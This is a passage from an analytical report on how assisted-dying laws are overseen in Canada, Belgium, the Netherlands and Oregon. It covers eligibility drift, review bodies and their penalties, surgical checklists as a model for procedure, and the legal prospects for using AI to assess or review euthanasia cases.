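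Some members noted that assessors still follow a reading of "reasonably foreseeable" that developed from court rulings before 2021. At that time, patients had to meet this criterion to have an assisted death at all, so a generous reading gave access to people who would otherwise have had none. Now, patients who meet it are exempt from the longer assessment, and those who don't can still have an assisted death if they meet the other criteria. The same generous reading may therefore now weaken a safeguard.

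### Limits that have held

Oregon's law took effect in 1997 and still requires an illness expected to cause death within six months. The state has changed other rules. Since 2020, patients likely to die during the waiting period have been exempt from it. In 2022 Oregon stopped enforcing the requirement that patients live in the state, and in 2023 it repealed the requirement. Dropping the residency requirement widened eligibility but did not change how ill a patient must be.

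Review probably contributed little to this stability, because Oregon has no committee that judges the merits of each case as the Dutch committees do. A six-month limit is harder to interpret broadly than a phrase such as "reasonably foreseeable". But it still leaves some room for interpretation, because Oregon's definition does not specify whether a doctor should assume that the patient will accept treatment. Someone with diabetes who stops taking insulin could therefore raise the same question there as the woman in Ontario did.

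Belgium also shows some stability. Several proposals to allow euthanasia for people with advanced dementia have failed in parliament. Written directives apply only to patients who are irreversibly unconscious, and doctors relied on such directives in just six cases in 2025, down from 19 in 2023. Psychiatric cases have grown more slowly than critics feared. *Lessons from Belgium* (Vandenberghe, 2025) reports a peak of 54 in 2013 and no upward trend after that. The 74 cases in 2025 exceed that peak, but psychiatric conditions accounted for a smaller share of all cases (1.6%) than in 2014 (2.3%).

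However, the psychiatric count leaves out patients whose psychiatric disorder was one of several conditions, because the commission records them under polypathology. According to Wels and Hamarat, 11.3% of the polypathology cases up to 2023 included a psychiatric disorder. That is about 580 people, compared with 427 in the psychiatric category. Their other illnesses may have been the main reason for their requests. But if doctors became more willing to record psychiatric patients' physical complaints as well, the psychiatric category would look stable even while more of these patients received euthanasia.

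### Erosion or ordinary interpretation

These developments can be read as the erosion of a limit or as the normal application of open terms to new cases. The second reading has strong support in the Netherlands. Marijnissen and colleagues explain that the Dutch act uses general terms on purpose, so that case law can adapt them to new medical possibilities and social developments without constant amendments. In Belgium, the choice of reading depends a good deal on what one takes the law to be for. In *The Law and Bioethics of End-of-Life Decisions in Belgium*, Genicot calls the patient's autonomy the cornerstone of Belgian medical law. He was co-chair of the federal commission at the time but was speaking for himself. A reviewer who shares his view will tend to resolve doubts in favour of the patient's request, while one who thinks the law made a narrow exception for desperate medical cases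 will tend to resolve them against it. Asking what parliament meant may not help, since Belgians still dispute whether their legislators intended to include psychiatric suffering at all.

A more useful test is whether a criterion still excludes anyone who wants to meet it. The woman's assessors in Ontario treated a treatable condition as incurable if the patient refused treatment. On that reading, the criterion excludes only people who accept treatment, so a patient can meet it by refusing. This is better evidence of erosion than the national totals, although one selected case cannot show how many assessors read the law that way. The Dutch ruling on directives passes the test more easily, because a doctor must still find that the patient is suffering unbearably at the time. A contented patient with advanced dementia therefore does not qualify, whatever she wrote in her directive.

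The published figures on Belgian polypathology cases do not settle whether the eligibility criteria have widened. It would help to know which elderly patients with several chronic conditions were refused euthanasia, and why. If doctors regularly refuse people who are mainly tired of life, the category has limits, and its growth may reflect ageing and awareness. If they refuse almost nobody, Raus and colleagues are probably right.

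### The record a reviewer would need

To tell the two apart, a reviewer would first need a record of refused requests, including the criterion each patient failed to meet. Approved cases alone cannot show where eligibility ends. Doctors would have to report refusals in a common format, and a patient whom one doctor refused and another accepted should appear as a single case.

The record should also contain the facts behind each conclusion. A tick in a box for "death not expected in the short term" doesn't show whether the doctor was thinking of three months or twelve. An estimate in months would let reviewers apply the same cut-off every year. The word "irreversible" is less useful than a list of what the patient could still do, which treatments she had refused and what they might have achieved. Reviewers should receive the consultants' own reports, especially when a consultant disagrees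 with the doctor. In Ontario, many committee members with experience of assisted dying said that files often leave out the reasoning and expertise behind a decision, partly because practitioners lack the time to write it all down.

With such records, researchers could test for drift directly. They could take files from ten years ago, including refusals, remove the dates, mix them with current files and give them all to today's reviewers. If the reviewers approved many requests that doctors had refused as ineligible at the time, the threshold would have moved. The researchers would have to leave out conditions for which treatment had changed, because a patient who had a reasonable alternative ten years ago may have none today, or the reverse.

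## What happens when reviewers find a breach?

A review body that finds a breach can teach the doctor or punish her. Teaching suits a doctor who meant to follow the rules and got one wrong. It does her little harm, so she has no strong reason to hide her next mistake. Punishment gives careless doctors a reason to take more care, including those whose cases reviewers have never questioned.

Punishing breaches can discourage doctors from reporting deaths, and reviewers get their evidence mostly from doctors. A doctor who knows she missed a step can compare the risks of reporting the death with those of keeping quiet. Where nobody looks for unreported deaths, keeping quiet carries almost no risk, and a heavier penalty for reported breaches makes it more attractive. A fine for late reports would hardly have helped with one Belgian doctor, who told Archer and colleagues about remembering, two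 weeks after a death, that the report was still missing. By then it seemed unrealistic to file one, and the doctor reasoned that the procedure itself had gone well.

### Ontario's graded responses

In Ontario, a team of registered nurses at the coroner's office reviews every assisted death. The *2023 Medical Assistance in Dying (MAiD) Review Team Annual Report*, from the Office of the Chief Coroner for Ontario, lists 4,644 such deaths in 2023. The nurses checked the electronic report on each one and found no concerns in 3,861. They looked more closely at 512 deaths that called for caution, such as those of patients who had dementia or whose natural death was not reasonably foreseeable. In all, they investigated 315 deaths, most often because an accident or injury had played a part. The team also contacts a relative or other representative of each patient, a witness the Dutch committees usually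 do not hear from.

When the team finds a fault, it can respond at five levels, from an informal conversation to a report to the police. The chief coroner gave the totals in a conference presentation, Huyer (2024), in *Lessons Learned from the Coroner*:

| Response | October 2018 to December 2022 | 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal conversation or educational email | 212 | 160 | 372 |
| Formal notice | 35 | 17 | 52 |
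| Report to the regulatory college | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Report to the police | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All responses | 250 | 178 | 428 |

The coroner's office used informal conversations for departures from best practice or professional guidelines, which are not crimes, so Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, overstates the 428 cases by calling them "possible criminal violations". The 372 milder responses may still include legal breaches, because an educational email could concern either a practice problem or a breach of certain legal safeguards, and the totals do not separate the two.

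*Monitoring and Oversight of Medical Assistance in Dying in Ontario*, an earlier presentation (Huyer, 2020), gives examples of the faults. Some doctors sent documents late or miscounted the ten days of reflection that the law then required. Others did not properly record how they had concluded that the patient was eligible. In some cases the assessors found that the patient had capacity, while other clinicians' records suggested that the patient lacked it.

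Late forms and missing assessment notes both count as documentation faults, but missing notes are more serious. A late form doesn't suggest that the patient was ineligible, whereas a reviewer would need the notes to recognise an ineligible patient. The four reports to a college are the nearest thing to a count of ineligible patients, because a failure of eligibility was supposed to lead to at least a report. Some of the four may have concerned serious practice problems instead, and reviewers may have missed other ineligible patients.

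The response rate also depends on how closely the nurses check each case. In 2023 they responded to 14.7% of the deaths that were not reasonably foreseeable, compared with 3.7% of the others. More safeguards apply to the first group, but the nurses also request the records in all of those cases, whereas they rely on the form for most other deaths. If they read every patient's records, they would probably find more faults in the cases that now look unproblematic.

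### The 2026 escalation policy

The Office of the Chief Coroner for Ontario's *Oversight of medically assisted deaths in Ontario* describes a more structured policy, which has applied since 5 January 2026. A practitioner receives a formal notice for each of her first three legal faults, and the third also leads to an audit of her next three assisted deaths. If the audit finds nothing, her count returns to zero. Otherwise, she is asked to explain herself after a fourth fault and reported to her regulatory college after a fifth.

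This escalation can easily reset, even for a doctor whose cases have far more legal faults than average. If reviewers find a fault in one in ten of her cases, the chance that all three audited cases are clean is 0.9³, or 73%, so her count will probably return to zero. Doctors who seldom provide assisted dying may never reach an audit. In 2023, 23% of the doctors who provided it to patients whose death was foreseeable did so only once.

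Reviewers skip the ladder and send a case to the college at once if there was no independent second opinion or the patient did not have a serious and incurable condition. But a doctor who ends a patient's life before the ninety-day assessment period is over normally receives only a notice, even though that period is a legal requirement and not a matter of paperwork.

The policy reserves reports to the police for cases in which the patient's age, capacity or freedom from pressure was "not clearly established". Reviewers have the weakest evidence on capacity and freedom from pressure. Huyer conceded in 2020 that it is hard to determine a patient's capacity after death. The framework he presented in 2024 already ranked capacity as a matter for the police. Reviewers had repeatedly raised concerns about capacity, but by the end of 2023 they had reported nobody to the police. The office seems to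 have wanted more proof than a file can usually provide.

The coroner's office explains its mild approach partly by the effect its responses could have on "practitioner engagement". It has reason to worry, because in 2023 ten providers carried out a quarter of Ontario's assisted deaths among people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable. If one of them stopped, many patients might have to wait. But this concentration is also a reason to be strict, because a bad habit in one of those ten would affect far more patients than one in someone who provides a single assisted death a year.

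### A doctor cautioned in 2026

Patients' families and others can also complain directly to a regulatory college, which can impose penalties that the coroner cannot. CP24's *London, Ont. physician who met patient at coffee shop to discuss MAID* (2026) describes two complaints against the physician, James MacLean.

The details of the first case match those of Mr A, the man with inflammatory bowel disease whose death the coroner's Death Review Committee had discussed in 2024. MacLean assessed him outside a coffee shop and sent him more text messages than the assessment required. Members of the committee had disagreed about whether MacLean should have driven him to the place where he died, but the college thought MacLean's conduct as a whole created a risk that he would be seen as influencing the patient.

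The other patient had signed a waiver of final consent and then become unresponsive. MacLean gave the anaesthetic but could not find the muscle relaxant in his briefcase. He pronounced the patient dead and left, but the patient then began to breathe again. He went back and gave more drugs, including the relaxant.

The college cautioned MacLean and placed him under supervision for six months, during which he may continue to practise. The Catholic Herald (2026) reports that the college also found, in five of twenty charts, that his conduct had exposed patients to harm or was likely to. The charts came from a doctor who had already attracted complaints, so they do not show how common such faults are elsewhere. Macdonald and Blaze Baum (2026) report in *Case of disciplined MAID doctor divides experts* that experts disagreed about whether the outcome showed that oversight was strong enough.

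### What prosecutors and regulators do

A referral can end without a penalty. The head of Quebec's oversight body said that 15 of 3,663 assisted deaths in one year, or 0.4%, had not complied with the law. The doctors' regulator took no disciplinary action, according to *Response to Medical Assistance in Dying, Palliative Care, Safety, and Structural Vulnerability*, an article critical of Canadian practice.

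Dutch committees cannot punish doctors either. They send each finding of breach to the public prosecutors and the health inspectorate. The inspectorate can bring a disciplinary complaint, but it usually discusses the case with the doctor and closes it if she has learned from the breach. Prosecutors nearly always drop the case, and the dementia case tried in 2019 was the first prosecution under the 2002 act.

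This leniency is easier to understand given that the committees find breaches such as a badly handled drip, over which few people would want a criminal trial. But Irene Tuffrey-Wijne, a professor of palliative care who has studied the committees' case reports, argued in the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) that only procedural criteria can be checked after a death. If she is right, more serious breaches, such as ending the life of someone whose request was not free, will seldom reach a prosecutor through the committees.

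Belgium's commission can ask a doctor for clarification, but it needs a two-thirds majority to refer her to the prosecutor. Its sixteen members are eight doctors, four lawyers and four people who work with incurably ill patients. If all sixteen vote, six can block a referral, so the doctors could block one on their own. Jan Bernheim, a Belgian oncologist who considers peer scrutiny the most important safeguard, told the Health and Social Care Committee of only one prosecution that had begun with a referral from the commission.

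Belgium's best-known euthanasia trial concerned Tine Nys, who was 38 when a doctor ended her life in 2010 because of psychiatric suffering. The commission approved the case, but her sisters complained, and prosecutors eventually charged three doctors with poisoning. A jury in Ghent acquitted all three in January 2020. The euthanasia act had no penalties of its own, so even a procedural breach could make a doctor liable for poisoning. Belgium's Constitutional Court ruled in October 2022 that the law could not treat all breaches alike in this way. When the only formal penalty is that severe, reviewers have good reason not to use it, even for breaches that deserve some response.

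### Reviewers with a stake in the case

Reviewers may also be lenient because they are too close to the people they review. The European Court of Human Rights considered this problem in *Mortier v. Belgium* (2022). Tom Mortier's mother, Godelieva De Troyer, had suffered from depression for about forty years and died by euthanasia in 2012. The doctor who performed it co-chaired the federal commission that then reviewed and approved the case.

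The court found no violation of the right to life in the Belgian law itself or in the way the euthanasia took place. But it found that Belgium had failed to examine the death properly, because the commission was not independent and the later criminal investigation took too long. The commission normally read an anonymous part of the file first, so a member could recognise his own case when his colleagues did not. A member in that position customarily stayed silent, and the court held that leaving this to his discretion was not enough to ensure the commission's independence.

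A rule that members must withdraw from their own cases would solve that problem. But although people who perform euthanasia know best how it can go wrong, they may still share assumptions that an outsider would question.

Ontario's Death Review Committee was an attempt to bring in outsiders. It advises the coroner but does not impose penalties. The Office of the Chief Coroner for Ontario promised "independent expert review" in its 2023 *MAiD Death Review Committee Call for Members*, but rewrote the role when the first term ended in 2026. According to the Western Standard, which draws on documents obtained by the Globe and Mail, the new posting is for experts "interested in supporting MAiD practice" who will give guidance to practitioners. The committee will shrink from sixteen members to eight.

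Critics think the purpose of overhauling Ontario's MAID oversight committee is to remove dissenters (Macdonald, 2026). Ramona Coelho, a former member, fears a "closed loop" of practitioners and supporters. Trudo Lemmens, another former member, says the coroner's office justified the change partly by the difficulty of managing diverse views. The coroner maintains that the committee will still provide independent review, and the minister responsible promises "diverse viewpoints". Much depends on whom they appoint. A committee of supporters could still give excellent advice on what to do when an intravenous drip fails, but it would be less likely to ask whether a tremor is serious enough to qualify a patient for MAID, a question that openly divided the old committee.

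In British Columbia, the official who runs the assisted dying programme also led the unit that oversees it, according to an investigation by The B.C. Catholic quoted by the anti-euthanasia campaigner Alex Schadenberg. The newspaper obtained government documents that recorded thousands of paperwork errors among 2,767 assisted deaths in 2023. The unit was therefore recording errors even though it was not independent. One file can contain several errors, and the total does not show how many patients failed to meet a criterion. The newspaper's stronger complaint is that the public was not told about violations.

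### Does teaching work?

Huyer reported in 2020 that practitioners rarely repeat a fault after feedback. This is the most direct evidence for Ontario's approach, but repeats would be rare even if feedback had no effect. About 2% of cases led to a response between 2018 and 2022. If every case carried that risk, a doctor with ten cases a year would have only an 18% chance of receiving another response in the following year. To show that feedback works, the coroner would have to compare doctors' fault rates before and after it, and account for doctors often doing better by chance after a mistake.

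The same office's later figures include some doctors who improved slowly or not at all. By the end of 2022, eleven providers had each received more than three responses, together at least 44 of the 250. Some of them may have handled hundreds of deaths, in which case four faults would be few.

The best evidence that leniency encourages candour comes from the Netherlands, where reporting rose sharply in the 1990s, when doctors could see that a report seldom led to prosecution. Fear of the law seems to explain few of the cases that still go unreported, at least by doctors' own account, so moderate penalties might reduce reporting less than their opponents expect. Penalties can also make doctors more careful. A Belgian general practitioner, for example, began to seek extra opinions after the Nys trial. No one has measured how many others did the same, or how many stopped accepting difficult patients.

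The Ontario figures give little support to the plausible objection that a breach without consequences becomes normal. Responses of all kinds rose from 2.2% of cases in 2018–2022 to 3.8% in 2023, when the electronic form changed what reviewers could see. Formal notices, which are less likely to reflect trivial errors, rose from 0.30% to 0.37%, which could be chance. Doctors may still have come to treat some rules as optional without reviewers noticing.

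Ontario's policy denies lenient treatment to practitioners who knowingly disregarded the rules. That distinction is sensible, but a single file will rarely show whether a doctor miscounted the ninety days or ignored them. The same fault in several of her files would be much better evidence, but the coroner's office weakens that evidence by resetting her count of faults after three clean cases.

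## Why do checklists work for some tasks and fail for others?

Some faults that Ontario's coroner finds in assisted deaths are simple slips, such as a late document or a miscounted waiting period. The usual remedy for a slip is a checklist, a list of steps that people confirm one by one. People may also want to use checklists for harder questions, such as whether a patient's request is voluntary. The best evidence on what a checklist can do comes from surgery, where researchers have counted patient deaths before and after hospitals adopted one.

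### The surgical checklist

In 2007 and 2008, eight hospitals from Seattle to New Delhi tried a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. Surgical teams paused before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room. Each time, they confirmed aloud that they had taken basic precautions, such as checking the patient's identity, giving antibiotics or counting the sponges. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser et al., 2009) compared patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist with those who had surgery afterwards. Deaths fell by almost half and complications by more than a third.

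A much larger test came from Ontario, where hospitals adopted surgical checklists between 2008 and 2010, when the health ministry was planning to publish how often each hospital used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after and found no significant fall in deaths or complications.

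| | Eight hospitals | Ontario (101 hospitals) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

One explanation is that the Ontario study was too small to detect a real benefit. *When checklists work and when they don't*, a reply on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, points out that three months is a short period and that a fifth of the operations were on eyes, which almost nobody dies from. Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change* attributes similar objections to Atul Gawande, a surgeon who worked on the 2009 study. These objections are partly right. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, so the checklist may have saved some lives in Ontario.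 But the interval rules out a drop close to the one in the eight hospitals.

Another explanation is that many Ontario teams did not really use the checklist. At each of the eight hospitals, a local investigator led the project and the research team helped train the staff. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational or other special programme, but nobody required them to train whole teams. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations, but no outsider observed whether they did. The surgeon Lucian Leape wrote in an editorial, quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, that "gaming is universal" and that whoever handles the paperwork will make sure every box is ticked.

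Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death fell sharply for patients whose checklists were fully completed, but not for the rest. This is weaker evidence for the checklist than it looks, because a team rushing a bleeding patient into surgery has less time to complete it, and that patient is also more likely to die.

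The 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no control group, and staff who know that researchers are studying them may take more care (the Hawthorne effect). At one of the eight hospitals, in a high-income country, teams took all six tracked precautions in 94% of operations both before and after the checklist was introduced. Complications there still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, which the six precautions cannot explain. The new team briefings might explain it, since none of the eight hospitals had held formal ones before, but so might the Hawthorne effect.

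Later trials have not fully resolved the disagreement. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (De Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) describes two randomised trials of the checklist. Deaths fell in the Indian trial, but the overall complication rate did not. Complications fell in the Norwegian trial, but the researchers excluded the quarter of operations in which teams had not followed the checklist, and those may have been the difficult ones. Across the review's 25 studies, complications fell in poorer settings but apparently not in developed countries, according to a summary by AHRQ PSNet (2017), an American patient safety site. So the checklist probably helps most where staff often skip basic precautions. Observing how teams use the checklist would tell researchers more, but only 38% of the 300 studies reviewed in *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and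 patient outcomes* (2022) described this at all.

### What makes a step suitable for a checklist

*Design approaches for developing quality checklists in healthcare organizations* describes how pilots began to use checklists after an aircraft accident in 1935. Two expert pilots died because nobody had released a lock on the plane's controls before take-off. They knew how to release it and would have wanted to, so they needed only a reminder.

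Antibiotics before surgery are a similar case. At one of the poorer hospitals in the 2009 study, the share of patients who received them properly rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The task meets four conditions that make a checklist useful. Doctors know the right step, which is to give the drug within an hour before the first cut. The main error is leaving it out. Anyone in the room can see whether it has happened. Finally, the step itself protects the patient, so it does some good even if the team's only motive is to fill in the form.

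Injecting the drugs in euthanasia meets these conditions fairly well, since a doctor can forget to check that the patient is in a coma and a colleague could see whether she checked. Deciding whether suffering is unbearable meets almost none of them. The Dutch committees similarly check some criteria as facts and test others only for reasonableness.

However, a checklist can also prompt people to use their judgment. Before the first cut, the surgeon has to tell the team which critical or unexpected steps the operation may involve. A nurse might hear this and fetch extra blood, or the surgeon might mumble a sentence that nobody hears. The team would tick the same box in both cases. The item can still be worth having, as long as nobody treats the tick as proof that the conversation was good.

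### How a judgment turns into a tick

People often treat a completed checklist as proof of careful work, especially when they weren't in the room to see it. But Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A completed checklist is a fair sign of a careful team while nothing depends on it. Once the ministry publishes completion rates, staff have a reason to complete the form whatever the team did, so the rate becomes a weaker sign of careful work. Ontario hospitals reported a completion rate of 92% in the three months before publication became compulsory and never less than 98% afterwards. Some of that rise was probably real, because a few hospitals were still introducing the checklist. But if such a high rate measured what the ministry cared about, surgery should have been safer, and deaths barely changed.

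Organisations may also build procedures mainly for others to see. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures partly to look legitimate, and then keep those structures only loosely connected to daily work. Lauren Edelman and her colleagues applied this idea to American employers, who responded to vague laws against discrimination by setting up complaints procedures and equal opportunity offices. Many of these offices had no power to change anything. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined a representative sample of federal court opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when the judge treated such structures as evidence that there had been no discrimination, without asking whether the structures worked.

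This does not prove that the structures swayed the judges. A judge who has already decided for the employer may mention its complaints procedure to support that decision, and some employers with good procedures may really have treated people fairly. But *When organizations rule*, an earlier analysis of the same cases by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, found that judges were especially likely to rely on the structures when they had to infer the employer's intention, which nobody can observe. Whether a patient's request is free is equally hard to observe, so reviewers of assisted deaths may also tend to rely on whatever the file shows.

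Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, noticed a related problem in auditing. Auditors cannot examine everything an organisation does, so they look at its controls, meaning the policies, signatures and records that should keep the work in order. This is sensible because good controls usually improve the work, but it also gives managers a reason to design controls that produce evidence for the auditor, who may then check that evidence and never examine the work itself. A case study of Power's research for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, gives the example of value-for-money audits, in which auditors promised to examine whether policies were effective but tended to focus on measurable outputs and cost-efficiency. Someone who audits hiring software could similarly confirm that the company has a fairness policy without testing whom the software rejects.

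### Values laundering

These failures all concern whether a procedure achieves its purpose. A procedure can also hide the fact that someone made a value judgment. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), an article on AI and American administrative law, considers which decisions courts can oversee by checking an agency's procedure. Checking procedure can work for benefit claims with fairly clear criteria. It is harder for technical rules, because judges can see that the agency gave reasons but cannot tell whether its science was sound. Caputo thinks it is "least adequate" for decisions that depend on contested values, such as how to balance privacy against security.

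He warns that these decisions are open to "values laundering", in which an AI system appears to settle a trade-off by neutral calculation and so obscures the value choice involved. He notes that critics have made the same charge against scientific advice to governments.

A paper form can have the same effect. If a health ministry defined unbearable suffering as a score of at least seven out of ten on a questionnaire, a nurse would add up the points, and a patient who scored six would not qualify. Whoever chose the threshold would have made a value judgment about every patient, though it would look as if nobody had made one about her. The ministry could avoid hiding that judgment, though it would still be making one, by saying openly that it chose seven and explaining why. Queensland's parliament did something like this when it wrote into the law that the patient's own view of her suffering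 prevails.

### The defence of procedure

Defenders of procedure can accept much of this and still prefer procedure to the alternatives. If nobody can verify a value judgment, abolishing the form will make the judgment harder to discover without improving it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that legitimacy is "not a luxury add-on to accurate decision systems" when the state uses its power over people. On this view, citizens are entitled to public rules, reasons, and a way to have a decision reviewed, even if an official could have reached the same result without them.

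A written reason is easier to challenge than a hunch. American agencies, for instance, must defend a decision in court on the reasons they gave when they made it, not on better ones they think of later. Fixed questions also help officials treat like cases alike. A doctor who must ask everyone the same questions is less likely to scrutinize a patient she finds difficult more closely than one she finds charming. A relative who later challenges the decision can use the record as evidence.

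Procedure matters most when people will never agree on the outcome. Members of Ontario's Death Review Committee disagreed about whether Ms B, who had struggled for years to find housing she could tolerate, should have qualified for an assisted death. They might still have agreed on who should assess her, what the assessors should ask and how someone could object. People who lose under rules they consider fair have a reason to accept the result, which they would not have if an official had simply decided. They lose that reason if they learn that the assessors made up their minds before filling in the form.

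Procedure also takes a lot of time and work. Caputo gives the example of an American limit on fine particles in the air, where changing one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page introduction to the rule. He adds that agencies learn to put effort into records that will survive review, which does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

### "Is the request voluntary? Yes/No"

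Suppose an assisted dying form asks the doctor to tick "yes" or "no" for whether the patient's request is voluntary. The surgical checklist has a similar-looking item, on which the team confirms that the patient has verified her consent. A patient can confirm on the spot that she has agreed to an operation. But whether a request for assisted dying is voluntary depends on why the patient made it, and a widow whose son wore her down with complaints might give the same answer as a woman nobody had pressured.

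The tick is nearly worthless as evidence for a reviewer. How much she should learn from it depends on this ratio:

strength of a "Yes" = share of free requests marked "Yes" ÷ share of pressured requests marked "Yes"

A "Yes" would be reassuring if doctors gave that answer much more often for voluntary requests than for pressured ones. But doctors do not go ahead when they notice pressure, so in completed cases they answer "Yes" almost every time, whether or not the patient was pressured. Ten thousand such forms would contain hardly more information than one, although a report that doctors had found every request voluntary would sound impressive.

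The question also makes a value judgment look like a factual finding. Two doctors could tick different boxes for Ms B because they disagree about whether her lack of a suitable home amounts to pressure, and the form has no space to record that disagreement.

Procedure still has some value here. A question about pressure might prompt a doctor who had not considered it to stop and ask, so it may protect patients before the death, even though it is of little use afterwards. It applies to every patient and makes the doctor answerable. If threatening messages from the son came to light, a regulator could ask her how she had arrived at "Yes". But because she has given no reasons, there is very little for anyone to challenge until such evidence turns up.

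A better form would separate the facts from the judgment. The doctor could record whether she spoke to the patient alone and for how long, who first mentioned assisted dying, and who would look after the patient if she lived another year. She could write down the patient's reasons in the patient's own words and explain why she considered the request free despite any pressure she had found. Reviewers could check some of the facts with other people. They could learn from the explanations that some doctors count a lack of housing as pressure and others do not, and parliament could then decide whether to set a common rule.

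This would take doctors longer. They would also learn which phrases satisfy reviewers, so writing the new answers could become as routine as ticking the old box. Reviewers might notice this if they read one doctor's files side by side and found ten patients giving the same reason in the same words, which would probably be the doctor's own.

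## Could AI assess requests or review completed cases?

The committees that review Dutch euthanasia cases have wondered whether AI could help them read the files. AI was one of the main topics at the symposium they held in 2023 for their 25th anniversary. *The prospects of using AI in euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide* (van Kolfschooten, 2024), a legal study responding to this interest, considers three uses. A doctor could use AI to assess a patient's request, a machine could help carry out euthanasia or assisted suicide, or the committees could use AI to review the reports.

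### What Dutch and European law allow

The Dutch euthanasia act does not specify whether a doctor may use software to judge a patient's capacity or to look for remaining treatments. Doctors already use similar software to choose treatments. But the Dutch medical association requires the doctor to talk to the patient in person, and the doctor may be liable if a tool she relied on causes harm. Software cannot replace the consultant, because the act requires the consultant to be an independent physician who sees the patient.

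The act also makes a doctor responsible for ending the patient's life with due medical care, and van Kolfschooten doubts that handing this task to a machine would meet that standard. A machine that only assists the doctor raises fewer problems. Three of the seven breaches in 2025 involved a failed drip, so a monitor that warned the doctor when a coma was too light might have prevented some of them.

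The law leaves the most room for AI in the review of completed cases. It does not prescribe how a secretary sorts the incoming files, so she could use software to help or perhaps even let it do the sorting. Committee members could also consult an AI system before they judge a case. But parliament would have to change the law before software could approve the unproblematic cases by itself.

The European Union's AI Act adds a second set of rules, which are stricter for riskier uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, none of which concerns assisted dying. The Act permits "high-risk" systems if they meet requirements such as good training data, registration in a public database and human oversight. Van Kolfschooten thought software for assessing requests could be high-risk, either as a medical device or because it controls access to health care. She expected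 software for reviewing completed cases would "most likely" be high-risk too, because it would help a judicial authority apply the law to facts.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cast doubt on her view of review software. The draft excludes "quasi-adjudicative bodies", such as a competition authority acting as an administrative body, from the term "judicial authority". The Dutch committees apply the law to individual cases, but they are not courts and cannot punish anyone, so the term probably excludes them too. If so, and unless another category applies, software that reviewed thousands of deaths could face fewer obligations than software that ranks applicants for social housing, because the draft lists the housing software as high-risk.

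The draft is stricter about software that a public body uses to decide who gets a health service. Such a system is high-risk even if it only helps an official decide which applications to examine more closely. This could cover software used by Spain's commissions, which decide on requests before the person dies. The category depends on what the system is for, so a provider cannot avoid it just by adding a human reviewer. A tool that only summarises medical reports can be exempt, as long as the official still checks the reports.

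None of the high-risk obligations apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as access to public services and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The second date would apply to medical devices, although *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes a separate proposal to regulate these mainly under their own rules. The draft guidelines are not binding. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

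### Software that assesses the patient

The Sarco is a capsule that fills with nitrogen when the person inside presses a button. Its developers want to add AI software that would first use compulsory questions to check the person's identity, state of mind and understanding of the decision. The capsule would work only after this check, and no doctor would need to take part.

A 64-year-old American woman was the first person to use the capsule, in Switzerland in 2024. The Swiss authorities arrested those involved and began to prepare a criminal case, as van Kolfschooten recounts in *The ‘Sarco Suicide Pod’ and Beyond*. The capsule contained no AI, so her death provides no evidence of how well the proposed test would work.

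It would be hard to test whether the software judges capacity correctly. The developers would need to try it on people whose capacity is already known, but clinicians can disagree about capacity, as Wilson Jones's experience of second opinions shows. Software could learn to match the clinicians where they agree. For the doubtful cases, someone would have to decide how much doubt is acceptable and build that decision into a pass mark. The person in the capsule would see only whether she had passed or failed, and not the value choice behind the result. Caputo calls this kind of hidden choice values laundering.

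The test would have some advantages over a doctor's assessment. Everyone would get the same questions, and the software could keep a complete record of the answers, which would give a reviewer better evidence than a ticked box. But people would soon learn the questions, and someone who failed might come back with better answers. The software would also do little to detect pressure. A widow whose son had pressured her into choosing to die would be alone in the capsule, but she would still have the same reasons to insist that the decision was her own.

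For patients who can no longer answer questions, bioethicists have proposed tools that predict which treatment they would want, based either on the choices of similar people or on what the patient wrote and said earlier. Researchers can partly test these tools by asking people who still have decision-making capacity what they would choose and comparing their answers with the predictions. But if 80% of people like the patient would refuse a treatment, a tool that has no other information about her will predict a refusal and be wrong for one in five such patients.

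A prediction also does not count as a request. The Dutch woman with Alzheimer's disease whose doctor was tried in 2019 had written that she wanted euthanasia "when I think the time is right". Software trained on her letters might have estimated when that time would come. A doctor could perhaps cite the estimate as evidence of what she meant, since Dutch doctors need not read a directive literally. Without a directive, the estimate would have no legal basis, because the act requires the patient to have asked. Once she had advanced dementia, no one could check whether the prediction still matched her wishes.

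### A test on 72 published verdicts

In an early experiment, described in *Exploring the role of AI in classifying, analyzing, and generating case reports*, Spitale, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested whether three kinds of software could identify the cases in which the committees had found a breach. They used the 72 reports that the committees had published in English, which dated from 2015 to 2019. The committees had found a breach in 16 of them.

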